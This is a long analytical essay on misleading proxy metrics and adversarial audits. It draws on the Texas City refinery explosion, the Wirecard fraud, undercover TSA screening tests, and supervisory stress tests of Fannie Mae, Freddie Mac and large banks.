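On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. their screen showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower, but the real level was 158 feet, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Sixteen minutes later, after the liquid had overflowed and formed a cloud of vapor, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

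BP's executives had judged safety at the Texas City refinery mainly by its injury rate. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that the rate was the "best ever". Three people died at the site that year, yet managers' bonuses went up. A senior BP safety executive said the company's leaders had considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved.

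Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls. *Process safety* is about preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, which are much rarer. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. New handrails and better gloves cut the injuries to 10, while neglected maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion to 2%. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 to 0.3 a year, but in 98 years out of 100 the records will show only that injuries have halved.

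Other figures at Texas City were getting worse. From 2002 to 2004, the number of leaks from pipes or equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%. The process-safety manager said this share had dropped after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

Both series may be misleading. Staff may have begun reporting a larger share of leaks, which would exaggerate the increase. The 95% may also have been inflated, since a survey in late 2004 found that people at the site tended to tick off safety tasks without considering the risk. If the bonus had encouraged this, part of the fall may reflect more honest records. But other evidence supported the same conclusion. In August 2004, the same manager reported that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's process-safety losses in refining that year. The site's safety plan, dated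 eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

So people at the refinery could see the danger, but the injury rate, the figure that mattered most to senior executives, did not reflect it. CSB called the low injury rate a misleading indicator of process safety. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reported that a separate panel under former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated on sites where they were high, and CSB found that this left less attention for places like Texas City.

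The same mistake was possible five years later. In April 2010, managers from BP and its contractor Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 workers.

### Do process-safety indicators predict accidents?

The CSB recommended that companies track two kinds of process-safety indicators. *Lagging* indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks, while *leading* indicators track whether people are doing what prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's trade group, published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The first tier counts larger releases, and the second counts smaller ones. The third counts occasions when a safety system had to respond or a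 process left its safe limits, and the fourth covers things like overdue inspections.

Texas City offers some evidence for the third tier. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose beyond the range of the level gauge in over three quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for more than an hour. A company that counted these events would have seen the problem that later caused the disaster. It would also have had years of warnings without an explosion, so the count could show that the startups were unsafe but not when one would end in disaster.

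One refinery isn't enough to judge how well such indicators work in general, because investigators who already know about a disaster will usually find some figure that was getting worse. In 2004, Texas City came 79th of 82 American refineries in an industry ranking of the share of time equipment was available to run. Three refineries did worse, so the ranking couldn't have singled out Texas City as the one that would explode.

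Even a good indicator would be hard to validate against disasters. Suppose a country has 130 refineries, each with an average yearly chance of disaster of one in 1,000. An indicator divides them into two equal groups, and the group it rates worse really is three times as dangerous. Over 20 years, the worse group would have about two disasters on average, and the better group fewer than one. A useless indicator could easily produce the same result by luck.

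Ordinary leaks are much more common than disasters, so researchers can get more data by testing whether overdue maintenance predicts leaks. This assumes that leaks and disasters have the same causes, which is more plausible for leaks than for falls because a leak of flammable liquid is often the first step toward an explosion. But counting fewer leaks as proof that the indicators prevent disasters would be circular. Better safety doesn't prove that the indicators predict anything either, since moving trailers away from dangerous equipment saves lives even if nobody can predict an explosion. Safer trailer placement was part of the progress since Texas City for which CSB praised the chemical industry in 2025, along with a standard on worker fatigue, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

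The new indicators also depend on what operators report. Before the explosion, the Texas City unit had eight incidents involving the same venting system, and three of them were not in any BP database. The site's safety plan said that some incidents went unreported because people feared the consequences. A drop in reported leaks could therefore mean that the equipment is safer or that staff are more afraid to report, and someone would have to look for unreported leaks to tell which.

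## Adversarial audits: Wirecard and undercover airport tests

Looking for unreported leaks would be a small adversarial audit. Adversarial audits differ from other audits in the searcher's incentive. An auditor who depends on the audited firm for next year's fee benefits from keeping the client happy, as in Gujarat. Someone who checks records for consistency benefits when the totals agree, and a forger can make them agree. An adversarial auditor gains little from a clean result, so they have a reason to keep looking after the first plausible explanation. However, someone who earns money from alarms may raise false ones.

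In finance, short sellers often play this role. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. Activist short sellers bet against a company first and then publish their case against it.

### The doubts about Wirecard

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for shops and websites. It joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, in 2018. Less than two years later it was insolvent and €1.9 billion was missing, roughly a quarter of its balance sheet (Jakubeit, 2021, *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin*). The later dates below come mostly from the Financial Times' *Wirecard* (2020) and Euronews (2022).

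| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The head of a shareholders' association attacks Wirecard's accounts. EY carries out a special audit and then becomes the regular auditor |
| 2015 | The Financial Times (FT) starts a series of blog posts questioning the accounts |
| 2016 | Anonymous short sellers calling themselves Zatarra allege money laundering |
| 2017 | EY gives Wirecard a clean audit |
| October 2018 | Whistleblowers tell the FT they fear that someone has quashed an internal investigation in Singapore |
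| January 2019 | The FT publishes its first story on Singapore, which Wirecard calls false |
| February 2019 | Singapore police raid Wirecard's offices. BaFin, the German financial regulator, bans short selling of Wirecard shares for two months |
| October 2019 | Wirecard hires KPMG for a special audit of the FT's allegations |
| April 28, 2020 | KPMG reports that Wirecard did not supply enough documents to settle all the allegations |
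| June 18, 2020 | EY refuses to approve the 2019 accounts because it cannot confirm that the €1.9 billion exists |
| June 25, 2020 | Wirecard files for insolvency |

The 2015 blog posts pointed to an apparent €250 million hole in the balance sheet, as Anderson recounts in *The Story of Wirecard's Rise and Fall*. The lead time was about five years counting from those posts, or almost 17 months counting from the first Singapore story. Counting from the 2008 attack would make it longer, but nobody has shown that any cash was missing then.

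### What the critics checked

In March 2019, the FT reported that outside partners handled half of Wirecard's business. They processed the payments and paid Wirecard a commission. Much of the resulting cash was supposedly in trust accounts in Asia, so both the sales and the money were far from head office.

Reporters visited the partners' addresses in the Philippines and found a retired seaman's house at one of them. They also contacted customers named in leaked spreadsheets, and several had never heard of the partner that was supposedly handling their payments. Other leaked documents described "round-tripping". Rappler explains that staff allegedly moved cash around Asian subsidiaries to pad the books. Short sellers and bloggers had earlier compared the filings of Wirecard's Asian businesses with what the company told investors.

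EY relied largely on documents from Wirecard and its trustee. After the collapse, the FT reported that for three years EY had not checked the balances directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. EY has said that an elaborate fraud deceived it. That may well be true, but forged documents are most likely to deceive an auditor who gets them from the suspect. In June 2020, two Philippine banks answered questions about the accounts, and both said the documents were false.

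Wirecard paid KPMG too, so the source of the fee can't be the whole explanation. Unlike EY, KPMG had to test specific accusations, and it could not do that by finding that the books were consistent. It reported that it lacked the evidence to determine whether the cash was missing, and seven weeks later EY declined to sign Wirecard's accounts.

### Why the regulator went after the critics

BaFin investigated Zatarra for market manipulation in 2016, according to Behavox's *Down to the Wire*, and investigated the FT on the same grounds in 2019. Munich prosecutors said they lacked sufficient grounds to investigate Wirecard over the newspaper's allegations, but then opened an investigation into an FT journalist. They dropped the case against the FT's reporters only in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

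BaFin had some reason to be suspicious. German authorities had prosecuted two men over the 2008 episode for hiding their own bets against Wirecard. The share price dropped with each new set of allegations, and somebody was profiting. Trades also show up in a regulator's data within days, while proving that accounts are false can take years. BaFin justified its ban by citing Wirecard's "importance for the economy" and a "serious threat to market confidence".

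The division of labor made things worse. BaFin policed trading itself, but a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, was the first to review companies' accounts. BaFin therefore sent the accounting question to the panel and kept the question about the traders. Answering one gave almost no evidence about the other, because a short seller who illegally hides a position can still be right about the company.

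The ban also removed the reward for investigating Wirecard, because nobody could open a new bet against the company for two months. Investors could easily read the ban as official support for Wirecard.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, had endorsed the ban at the time. Its later review, *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), strongly criticized German oversight, listing deficiencies in independence from companies and government, in market monitoring and in the panel's examinations. ESMA saw a heightened risk of political influence because BaFin had reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting, according to Gulf Times' *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud*.

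Germany has since abolished the panel's role and made BaFin directly responsible for examining accounts. In July 2024, ESMA was broadly satisfied with the changes, according to Vixio's *EU Financial Supervisor Satisfied With Germany's Post-Wirecard Progress* (2024). Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* reports that ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more clearly independent of the government and disclosure of its employees' own trades to be stricter.

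### How often short sellers are right

A short seller can profit as much from a false accusation as from a true one. Suppose a short seller sells borrowed shares at €100 and publishes an alarming report. If the price falls to €85 that day, buying the shares back earns €15 each, whether or not the report is true. If the short seller instead waits six months and the accusation is refuted, the price may be back at €100, and the borrowing fees leave a loss. The incentive to be right therefore depends on how long the short seller keeps the position open, which readers of the report usually don't know.

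In "Short and Distort", Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts argued that this kind of abuse is widespread among short sellers who write under pseudonyms. He found that share prices tended to fall after their articles and then rebound, as one would expect if the articles were misleading. Block (2022), the founder of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, replied that Mitts's own data show that the market largely believed the articles, and accused him of undisclosed conflicts of interest. Block isn't neutral either, because he makes his living from short selling. The rebound seems a better test of the articles' accuracy than whether the market believed them, because investors can believe a false report for a while.

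*Activist Short Sellers* (2023), by the student investment club BSIC, gives a more direct figure, though secondhand. It cites a study of 159 fraud allegations by activist short sellers, of which 30%, or about 48, ended in confirmed fraud. Some of the other 111 may also have been true but never proven. The allegations against Wirecard, for example, would have counted as unconfirmed in 2019. The share of true allegations could therefore be well above 30%, but this figure can't show how far above.

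If 30% is roughly right, a short seller's report is a good reason to investigate a company, though not to assume it is guilty. A supervisor who picked companies at random would almost certainly find fraud much less often.

Other studies use share prices, which are themselves only a proxy for whether an allegation is true. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) reports that targeted companies' shares usually fall, which suggests that the information is credible on average, but that results vary widely even among campaigns by the same activist. It describes a proposal to look at how much short selling took place before the report and how costly and risky it was. A large bet on shares that are expensive to borrow suggests that the short seller has strong evidence.

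Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) examined 940 American campaigns by activist short sellers from 2010 to 2017 and concluded that these sellers are, on average, informed investors who correct temporary overpricing. Prices reacted more strongly when the short seller had a better reputation. A firm that publishes under its own name loses some of that influence when it is wrong, while a pseudonymous author can start again under another name.

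Many short-selling campaigns can't be scored as true or false. Hedge funds ran 252 public campaigns from 1996 to 2015, and a common charge was that the shares were overpriced. Some campaigns alleging fraud have succeeded, though. Gotham City Research accused the Spanish Wi-Fi company Let's Gowex of a massive accounting fraud in 2014, and the company collapsed, as CUHK Business School recounts in its summary of Brendel and Ryans (2021), *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*.

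### Undercover tests at American airports

A government can pay adversaries a salary, so that they don't profit from raising false alarms. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening passengers at about 440 American airports. Its parent department, Homeland Security, has an inspector general whose staff pose as passengers and try to get prohibited items past the checkpoints.

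In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, or 96%. Government officials confirmed the result to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

The inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress in *Statement of John Roth* that the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training, which suggests that an ordinary attacker could have done the same. They tested eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners, and got consistent results at all of them. The failures involved equipment and procedures as well as people.

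Roth also said the results were not unexpected. His office had found serious weaknesses in earlier rounds of covert tests, and in 2014 it reported that checked baggage screening had not improved since 2009, despite an investment of over $550 million. TSA accepted all five recommendations in the 2014 report and had carried out four by June 2019, according to the inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2019).

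Later results are less precise because the government classifies them. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported that, according to a source who spoke to ABC News, the screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time, and 80% was "in the ballpark". CBS News put the figure at over 70%, according to FOX 11's *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*. The apparent drop from 96% is weak evidence that screening improved, because the tests may have differed in difficulty.

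### Why the routine scores looked fine

The TSA had plenty of performance data before 2015. Its new head told Congress that managers had concentrated on waiting times, which put pressure on officers to clear passengers quickly instead of resolving every alarm (Neffenger, 2015, *Statement of Peter Neffenger*). Officers did well in their annual proficiency tests, but those tests measured only whether they could search a bag properly while an examiner watched, not how they worked with a long queue and no examiner.

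The tests also became easier to pass. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that TSA added practice runs before the graded part of the 2015 tests, and that pass rates rose. TSA officials said the changes reduced needless anxiety. They may have, but passing after a rehearsal is even weaker evidence of how screeners perform on an ordinary day.

Another familiar figure was the number of confiscated weapons. Neffenger told Congress that officers had stopped over 2,200 firearms in fiscal year 2014. To judge the screening, one would also need to know how many got through:

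detection rate = caught / (caught + missed)

If the officers caught 90% of firearms, they missed about 240, and if they caught 20%, they missed 8,800. The number of confiscations is the same in both cases, and it can rise while detection gets worse, as long as more passengers bring guns.

TSA also used software that inserted pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so it knew how many there were to find. But in fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and headquarters did not analyze the national data for trends. The exercise also tested only the X-ray operators, who are one part of a checkpoint.

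TSA also ran its own undercover tests, but local staff carried them out, so each airport helped run its own adversarial audit. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse against the contractor. TSA's initial explanation was that local tests often weren't secret, because airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize.

Bringing in outsiders doesn't always make a test stricter. In 2010, TSA stopped using an outside contractor to grade the annual proficiency tests and gave the job to its own staff. Pass rates dipped, and officials attributed this to the new examiners being less flexible. The contractor may have had no reason to look hard for mistakes.

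### What TSA changed

Within 24 hours of receiving the first results in 2015, the secretary of Homeland Security called in TSA's leaders and demanded a plan. TSA retrained its officers and supervisors, started retesting its equipment and ended one practice that had let unvetted passengers use the faster lanes. It also began revising managers' scorecards to give security more weight relative to speed.

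TSA then set up a headquarters team to run the same undercover tests as local staff. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analyzed about 15,600 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the detection rates local testers reported still exceeded the headquarters team's by more than TSA's limit allowed. At one airport, GAO's staff saw the official in charge of local testing standing at the checkpoint during a test, as he routinely did.

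From fiscal year 2018, TSA included the difference between the two detection rates in the evaluations of the officials who run airport security. This gave them a reason to make local tests more realistic, but also to help screeners recognize the headquarters team, which would narrow the difference just as well.

Fixing the weaknesses took longer than finding them. In 2015, TSA created a process to resolve those that affected the whole system. Its inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

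In the next known round, in 2025, the inspector general again found serious vulnerabilities, but the department classified a key finding as top secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The people responsible for fixing the problem therefore couldn't study it. Then-secretary Kristi Noem testified that the department had already implemented all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. The next month, a senator complained that seven months had passed without corrective action, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026).

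### Finding failures and counting them

The 67 failures in 70 tests in 2015 prove that people could get prohibited items through American checkpoints, but not what share of all such items gets through. If the tests had been a random sample of attempts of the same kind, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 88% to 99%. But auditors choose what to try, and real passengers bring other things in other ways.

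Suppose there are several kinds of attempt. Kind k makes up a share wₖ of real cases, and screeners miss a fraction mₖ of it. The true overall miss rate is

M = Σ wₖ · mₖ

An auditor who tries the kinds in different proportions, aₖ, will instead observe Σ aₖ · mₖ. Suppose 99% of weapons belong to forgetful passengers and screeners miss 10% of those, while 1% belong to people trying to hide them and screeners miss 95%. The overall miss rate is about 11%, but an auditor who only imitates the second group will report 95%. Both figures are correct, but the 95% figure is more useful for stopping terrorists, because an attacker can also choose the method most likely to work.

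The choice of airports has a similar effect. According to GAO, in 2008 TSA's inspection office chose them by the likelihood of a terrorist attack. That is a sensible way to find dangerous weaknesses, but it can't produce a national average. The office later began choosing airports at random because it wanted to describe screening nationwide. This approach combines adversarial testing with the kind of random selection used in Gujarat's back-checks.

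Short sellers choose their targets too, so the 30% confirmation rate applies only to companies that looked bad enough to bet against. Wirecard's collapse doesn't show how many other German companies reported cash they didn't have. Audits of AI benchmarks have the same limitation because they usually start with the questions that look wrong.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, unless one knows how good the searcher is. Suppose there is a probability p that a serious failure exists, and the auditor would find it with probability d. If the auditor raises no false alarms, the probability that it exists after an empty search is

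p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability of a failure, p, is 10% before an audit, a clean result lowers it to about 2% when the auditor finds 80% of failures, but only to about 8% when the auditor finds 20%. EY's clean audits of Wirecard deserved little weight if EY was unlikely to notice missing cash. An organization can estimate an auditor's detection rate, d, by planting failures and counting how many the auditor finds, as TSA did with fake weapons.

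Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of the total. If one team finds a faults, another finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / c

Biologists use this method to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If the teams find 12 and 10 faults with 4 in common, the estimate is 30 in total. They have found 18 different faults, so about 12 remain undiscovered. But this assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If both teams mostly notice the obvious ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. This is likely when someone has hidden the worst faults on purpose.

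## Stress tests: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the large banks

An undercover test shows how well a checkpoint works today, but a bank's weakness may appear only in a recession, when many borrowers who have always paid on time lose their jobs at the same time. A supervisor can use a stress test to estimate how much capital the bank would have left after a recession.

### From an imagined recession to a capital ratio

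The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, tests the country's largest banks every year in four steps:

1. It writes a scenario. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) imagined unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices falling by 39%.
2. It uses statistical models, fitted to past loans, to turn the scenario into a loss rate for each kind of loan.
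3. It applies those rates to what each bank actually holds.
4. It adds the bank's projected income to its capital, subtracts the losses and divides the result by the bank's risk-weighted assets.

Here is an invented bank that starts with $96 billion of capital and $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%:

| Loans | Amount | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $100 billion | 18% | $18 billion |
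| Mortgages | $300 billion | 3% | $9 billion |
| Business loans | $200 billion | 8% | $16 billion |
| Commercial property | $100 billion | 9% | $9 billion |

The losses add up to $52 billion. If the bank earns $28 billion before losses over the same period, its ratio ends at

(96 + 28 − 52) / 800 = 9%

The legal minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes. The income projection matters as much as the loss projection. In the real 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708 billion of loan losses at 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio still fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and all 32 passed.

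Since 2020, the result has also helped determine how much capital a bank must hold. Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that each bank needs a buffer equal to its projected fall in the test plus a year's planned dividends. For the invented bank, the fall is three percentage points. The projected fall is a proxy for what the bank would lose in a real crisis, and a bank can hold less capital if it lowers that figure, much as it can by lowering its own default estimates. But the Fed runs the loss models itself, so they are harder for a bank to influence.

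### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, so they bear much of the loss when a homeowner defaults. In June 2008, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) analyzes the test and its failure.

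OFHEO needed almost a decade to finish the rule. Starting in the third quarter of 2002, it calculated every quarter whether each company could survive ten years of bad housing markets and sharp moves in interest rates. House prices in the scenario followed their actual path in Texas and three neighboring states from 1984 to 1993. In a 2002 paper, published in a series that carried Fannie Mae's name, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" for a company that met this standard.

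Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters to June 2008. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had barely met the test in 2003 and had missed a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. On September 6, 2008, the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

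### What was wrong with the calculation

OFHEO fitted its default model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To isolate the effect of this, Frame and colleagues ran the model with actual house prices and interest rates, so that wrong assumptions about the economy couldn't cause any error. For 2007 and 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual share was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, four to five times the prediction.

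Borrowers had changed. In the data from before 2000, people who put down less than 10% of the price were about four times as likely to default as people who put down 40% or more. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely to default in recent data. Re-estimating the same model every quarter on the latest seven years of loans would have roughly halved the forecast errors during the housing bust.

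Frame and colleagues also added variables that OFHEO had left out. Local unemployment and county-level house prices improved the forecasts much more than credit scores and missing proof of income, which barely helped despite their reputation in the crisis.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in reality. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for this, because no national index had ever recorded such a fall, and a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it saved. They criticize the timing more sharply, because prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

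To see why the timing matters, suppose someone buys a $200,000 house with a $180,000 loan at 6%. After two and a half years, she still owes about $174,000. In OFHEO's scenario the house is worth $204,000 by then, so if she loses her job, she can sell it and repay the loan. If prices had dropped 15% instead, the house would sell for $170,000, which wouldn't cover her debt.

The last problem was that OFHEO counted only the loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In the third quarter of 2008, the improved model projected losses of about 5.6% on loans from those two years and 0.3% on loans from 2003. A 2005 test of existing loans could not include the worst ones, because nobody had made them yet. OFHEO left out future loans deliberately. In 2002, GAO had advised against including new business because any assumption about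 future loans would be "inherently speculative".

### Running the test again

Frame and colleagues then repeated the stress test with better models. They covered only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the business, and compared projected losses with the legal minimum capital for guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans. The table shows when projected losses first exceeded that minimum.

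| Default model | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the end of 2006 |

Under OFHEO's own scenario, the original model showed a shortfall only in the quarter when the companies failed. Even then, its loss estimate was 0.51%, compared with 3.7% from the best model. Keeping the model up to date would have given up to a year's warning.

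The actual price path adds about another year, but nobody at OFHEO could have known that path in 2006. A cautious official could still have chosen one as severe, so the right-hand column shows what a harsher scenario could have achieved, not what a competent supervisor would certainly have seen.

Even the best version showed no shortfall until 2006, which implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because lending standards at the two companies had loosened only modestly. They blame the rule against counting new business, under which projected losses stayed low for years and then rose sharply just as the crash arrived.

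A warning at that point would have been difficult to act on. OFHEO would have had to make the companies raise huge sums quickly, charge more for guarantees or buy fewer mortgages. Any of these would have made home loans harder to get while house prices were falling, and might have deepened the crisis.

### A public model that nobody changed

The law required OFHEO to take public comment on its test, publish it and describe it so exactly that anyone with the data could run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model couldn't be a "black box". OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any significant change would have required going through the rulemaking process again. Frame and colleagues think this helps explain why the model wasn't updated.

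Politics probably mattered too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent over $170 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and Congress set OFHEO's budget each year. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, a draft of its 2005 budget would have withheld the money until its director was replaced. OFHEO therefore had reason to avoid changes that raised the companies' capital requirements, whether or not the model was public. It did make technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so the procedure didn't prevent all changes.

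The case is therefore decent evidence that publishing a model can keep regulators from updating it, but weaker evidence that firms exploit a published model's weaknesses. Frame and colleagues say that the published test would have allowed the two companies to take risks it measured badly, but they don't show that the companies picked loans for that reason.

A regulator can also publish a method without freezing its coefficients. A rule could have required OFHEO to re-estimate the same equation every year on the latest loans. The companies could still have reproduced the result, and according to the reconstruction above, the shortfall would have appeared three quarters sooner.

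### The American test of 2009

In early 2009, investors didn't know how much American banks would lose on mortgages, and many assumed the worst. The Treasury and the bank regulators tested the 19 largest institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. They published the scenario, the basic method and the result for each bank. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital and had six months to raise it. Nine of them raised the money from private sources. Bank shares recovered, and most accounts describe the tests as a success, including the one by Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time.

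The stress tests restored confidence, but that doesn't prove the loss estimates were right. The harsher scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and it averaged 9.3%. The scenario also assumed a much larger fall in house prices than occurred that year. Investors also had reason to be confident because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it. Taxpayers already had a stake in 18 of the 19 banks when the results came out. Because the banks had so much public money behind them, nobody found out whether $75 billion would have been enough on its own.

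### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors ran a similar test on 91 banks in July 2010 and found that seven were short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue of €85 billion, largely because of its banks.

A second round in July 2011 found eight of 90 banks short of capital, by €2.5 billion in total. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. In October it lost access to short-term funding, and governments had to break it up. The Spanish group that included Bankia also passed, and the state took it over in May 2012.

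The obvious fault was the choice of scenario. Investors most feared that Greece or another euro country would default, but neither test made banks mark down government bonds they planned to hold to maturity to anything like market prices. Assuming a default would have embarrassed governments that were promising there wouldn't be one. Dexia's case shows a different limit. A capital test measures whether a bank's assets are worth more than its debts, but a bank can also fail because lenders refuse to renew its short-term loans.

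European banks also did much of the calculation themselves, overseen by national supervisors. Europe had no common fund that could put capital directly into a weak bank, so finding a large shortfall would have left a government with a bill it might not be able to pay. U.S. officials had money ready for banks that remained short of capital, so they could announce that more than half the banks had failed the test.

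Regardless of its verdicts, the 2011 test was useful because supervisors published each bank's government bond holdings by country. Analysts who distrusted the test's scenario could therefore apply their own assumptions about Greece.

### The Federal Reserve's new rules

Publishing results after a test is now fairly uncontroversial in the United States, but publishing the models and scenarios in advance is disputed. According to Hintze (2026), bank trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024, complaining that its opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust outcomes. In 2025, the Fed proposed to make the test more transparent. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed announced the final rules on September 30, 2026, after the board approved them by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting.

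TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* sets out the main changes. Every year the Fed will invite public comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the worse result will count. From 2028, a bank's capital buffer will depend on the average of its last two tests. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements and leave total requirements about the same.

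The averaging could achieve that cut by itself. If Xₜ is the result in year t, the buffer follows Aₜ = (Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁)/2, and its change from one year to the next is

Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁ = (Xₜ − Xₜ₋₂)/2

When results vary at random around a steady level, averaging two years of them typically halves the buffer's year-to-year change. But the reform makes the requirement steadier partly by making it slower to respond to real deterioration. If a bank's projected fall in its capital ratio rises from three percentage points to five because it has taken on riskier loans, the buffer reflects a fall of four points in the first year and the full five only in the second.

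### The case for openness

Like all models, the Fed's contain mistakes, and the banks know their own loans better than the Fed does. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued in February 2026 that public feedback would help correct deficiencies in the models. Two provisions of the final rules came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

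Fairness is a separate argument for openness. A projected fall that is one percentage point too high requires the invented bank to hold $8 billion in extra capital. If the bank can't see the model, it can't show that the figure is wrong or tell whether a change from last year came from its own lending or from a revised equation. Bank groups also say that openness helps them plan their capital more carefully, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese report on the vote.

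Outsiders can also use a public model to show that a supervisor is too *lenient*. Frame and colleagues could rebuild OFHEO's test only because the law required OFHEO to publish it. But the first version of their paper appeared in 2013, nearly five years after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed.

### The case against

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would shift toward assets whose risk the published models understate. Suppose a model projects losses of 3% on hotel loans and 5% on warehouse loans, while a bank's own analysts expect 5% on both. By moving $20 billion from warehouse loans to hotel loans, the bank cuts its projected losses by $400 million without becoming safer. A bank that can't see the model has no such reason to prefer hotel loans. If every bank can see the same model, they may all shift toward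 hotel loans.

Barr also warned of a ratchet, since banks will object to errors that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the rest. This can bias a model even if every objection is correct. Say a model has twenty errors of $1 billion each, ten that overstate losses and ten that understate them, so they cancel out. Banks point out the ten overstatements, and the Fed rightly fixes them. The model now has half as many errors but understates losses by $10 billion. Advocacy groups could in principle report the understatements, but they don't have the banks' loan data.

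Barr saw the ratchet starting before any comments arrived. The new loss models in the 2025 proposal would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model would use the industry's own estimates, and banks would have a reason to make them more optimistic. His figures describe the proposal, not the final rules, and the Fed has since asked for comment on another revision of its income model.

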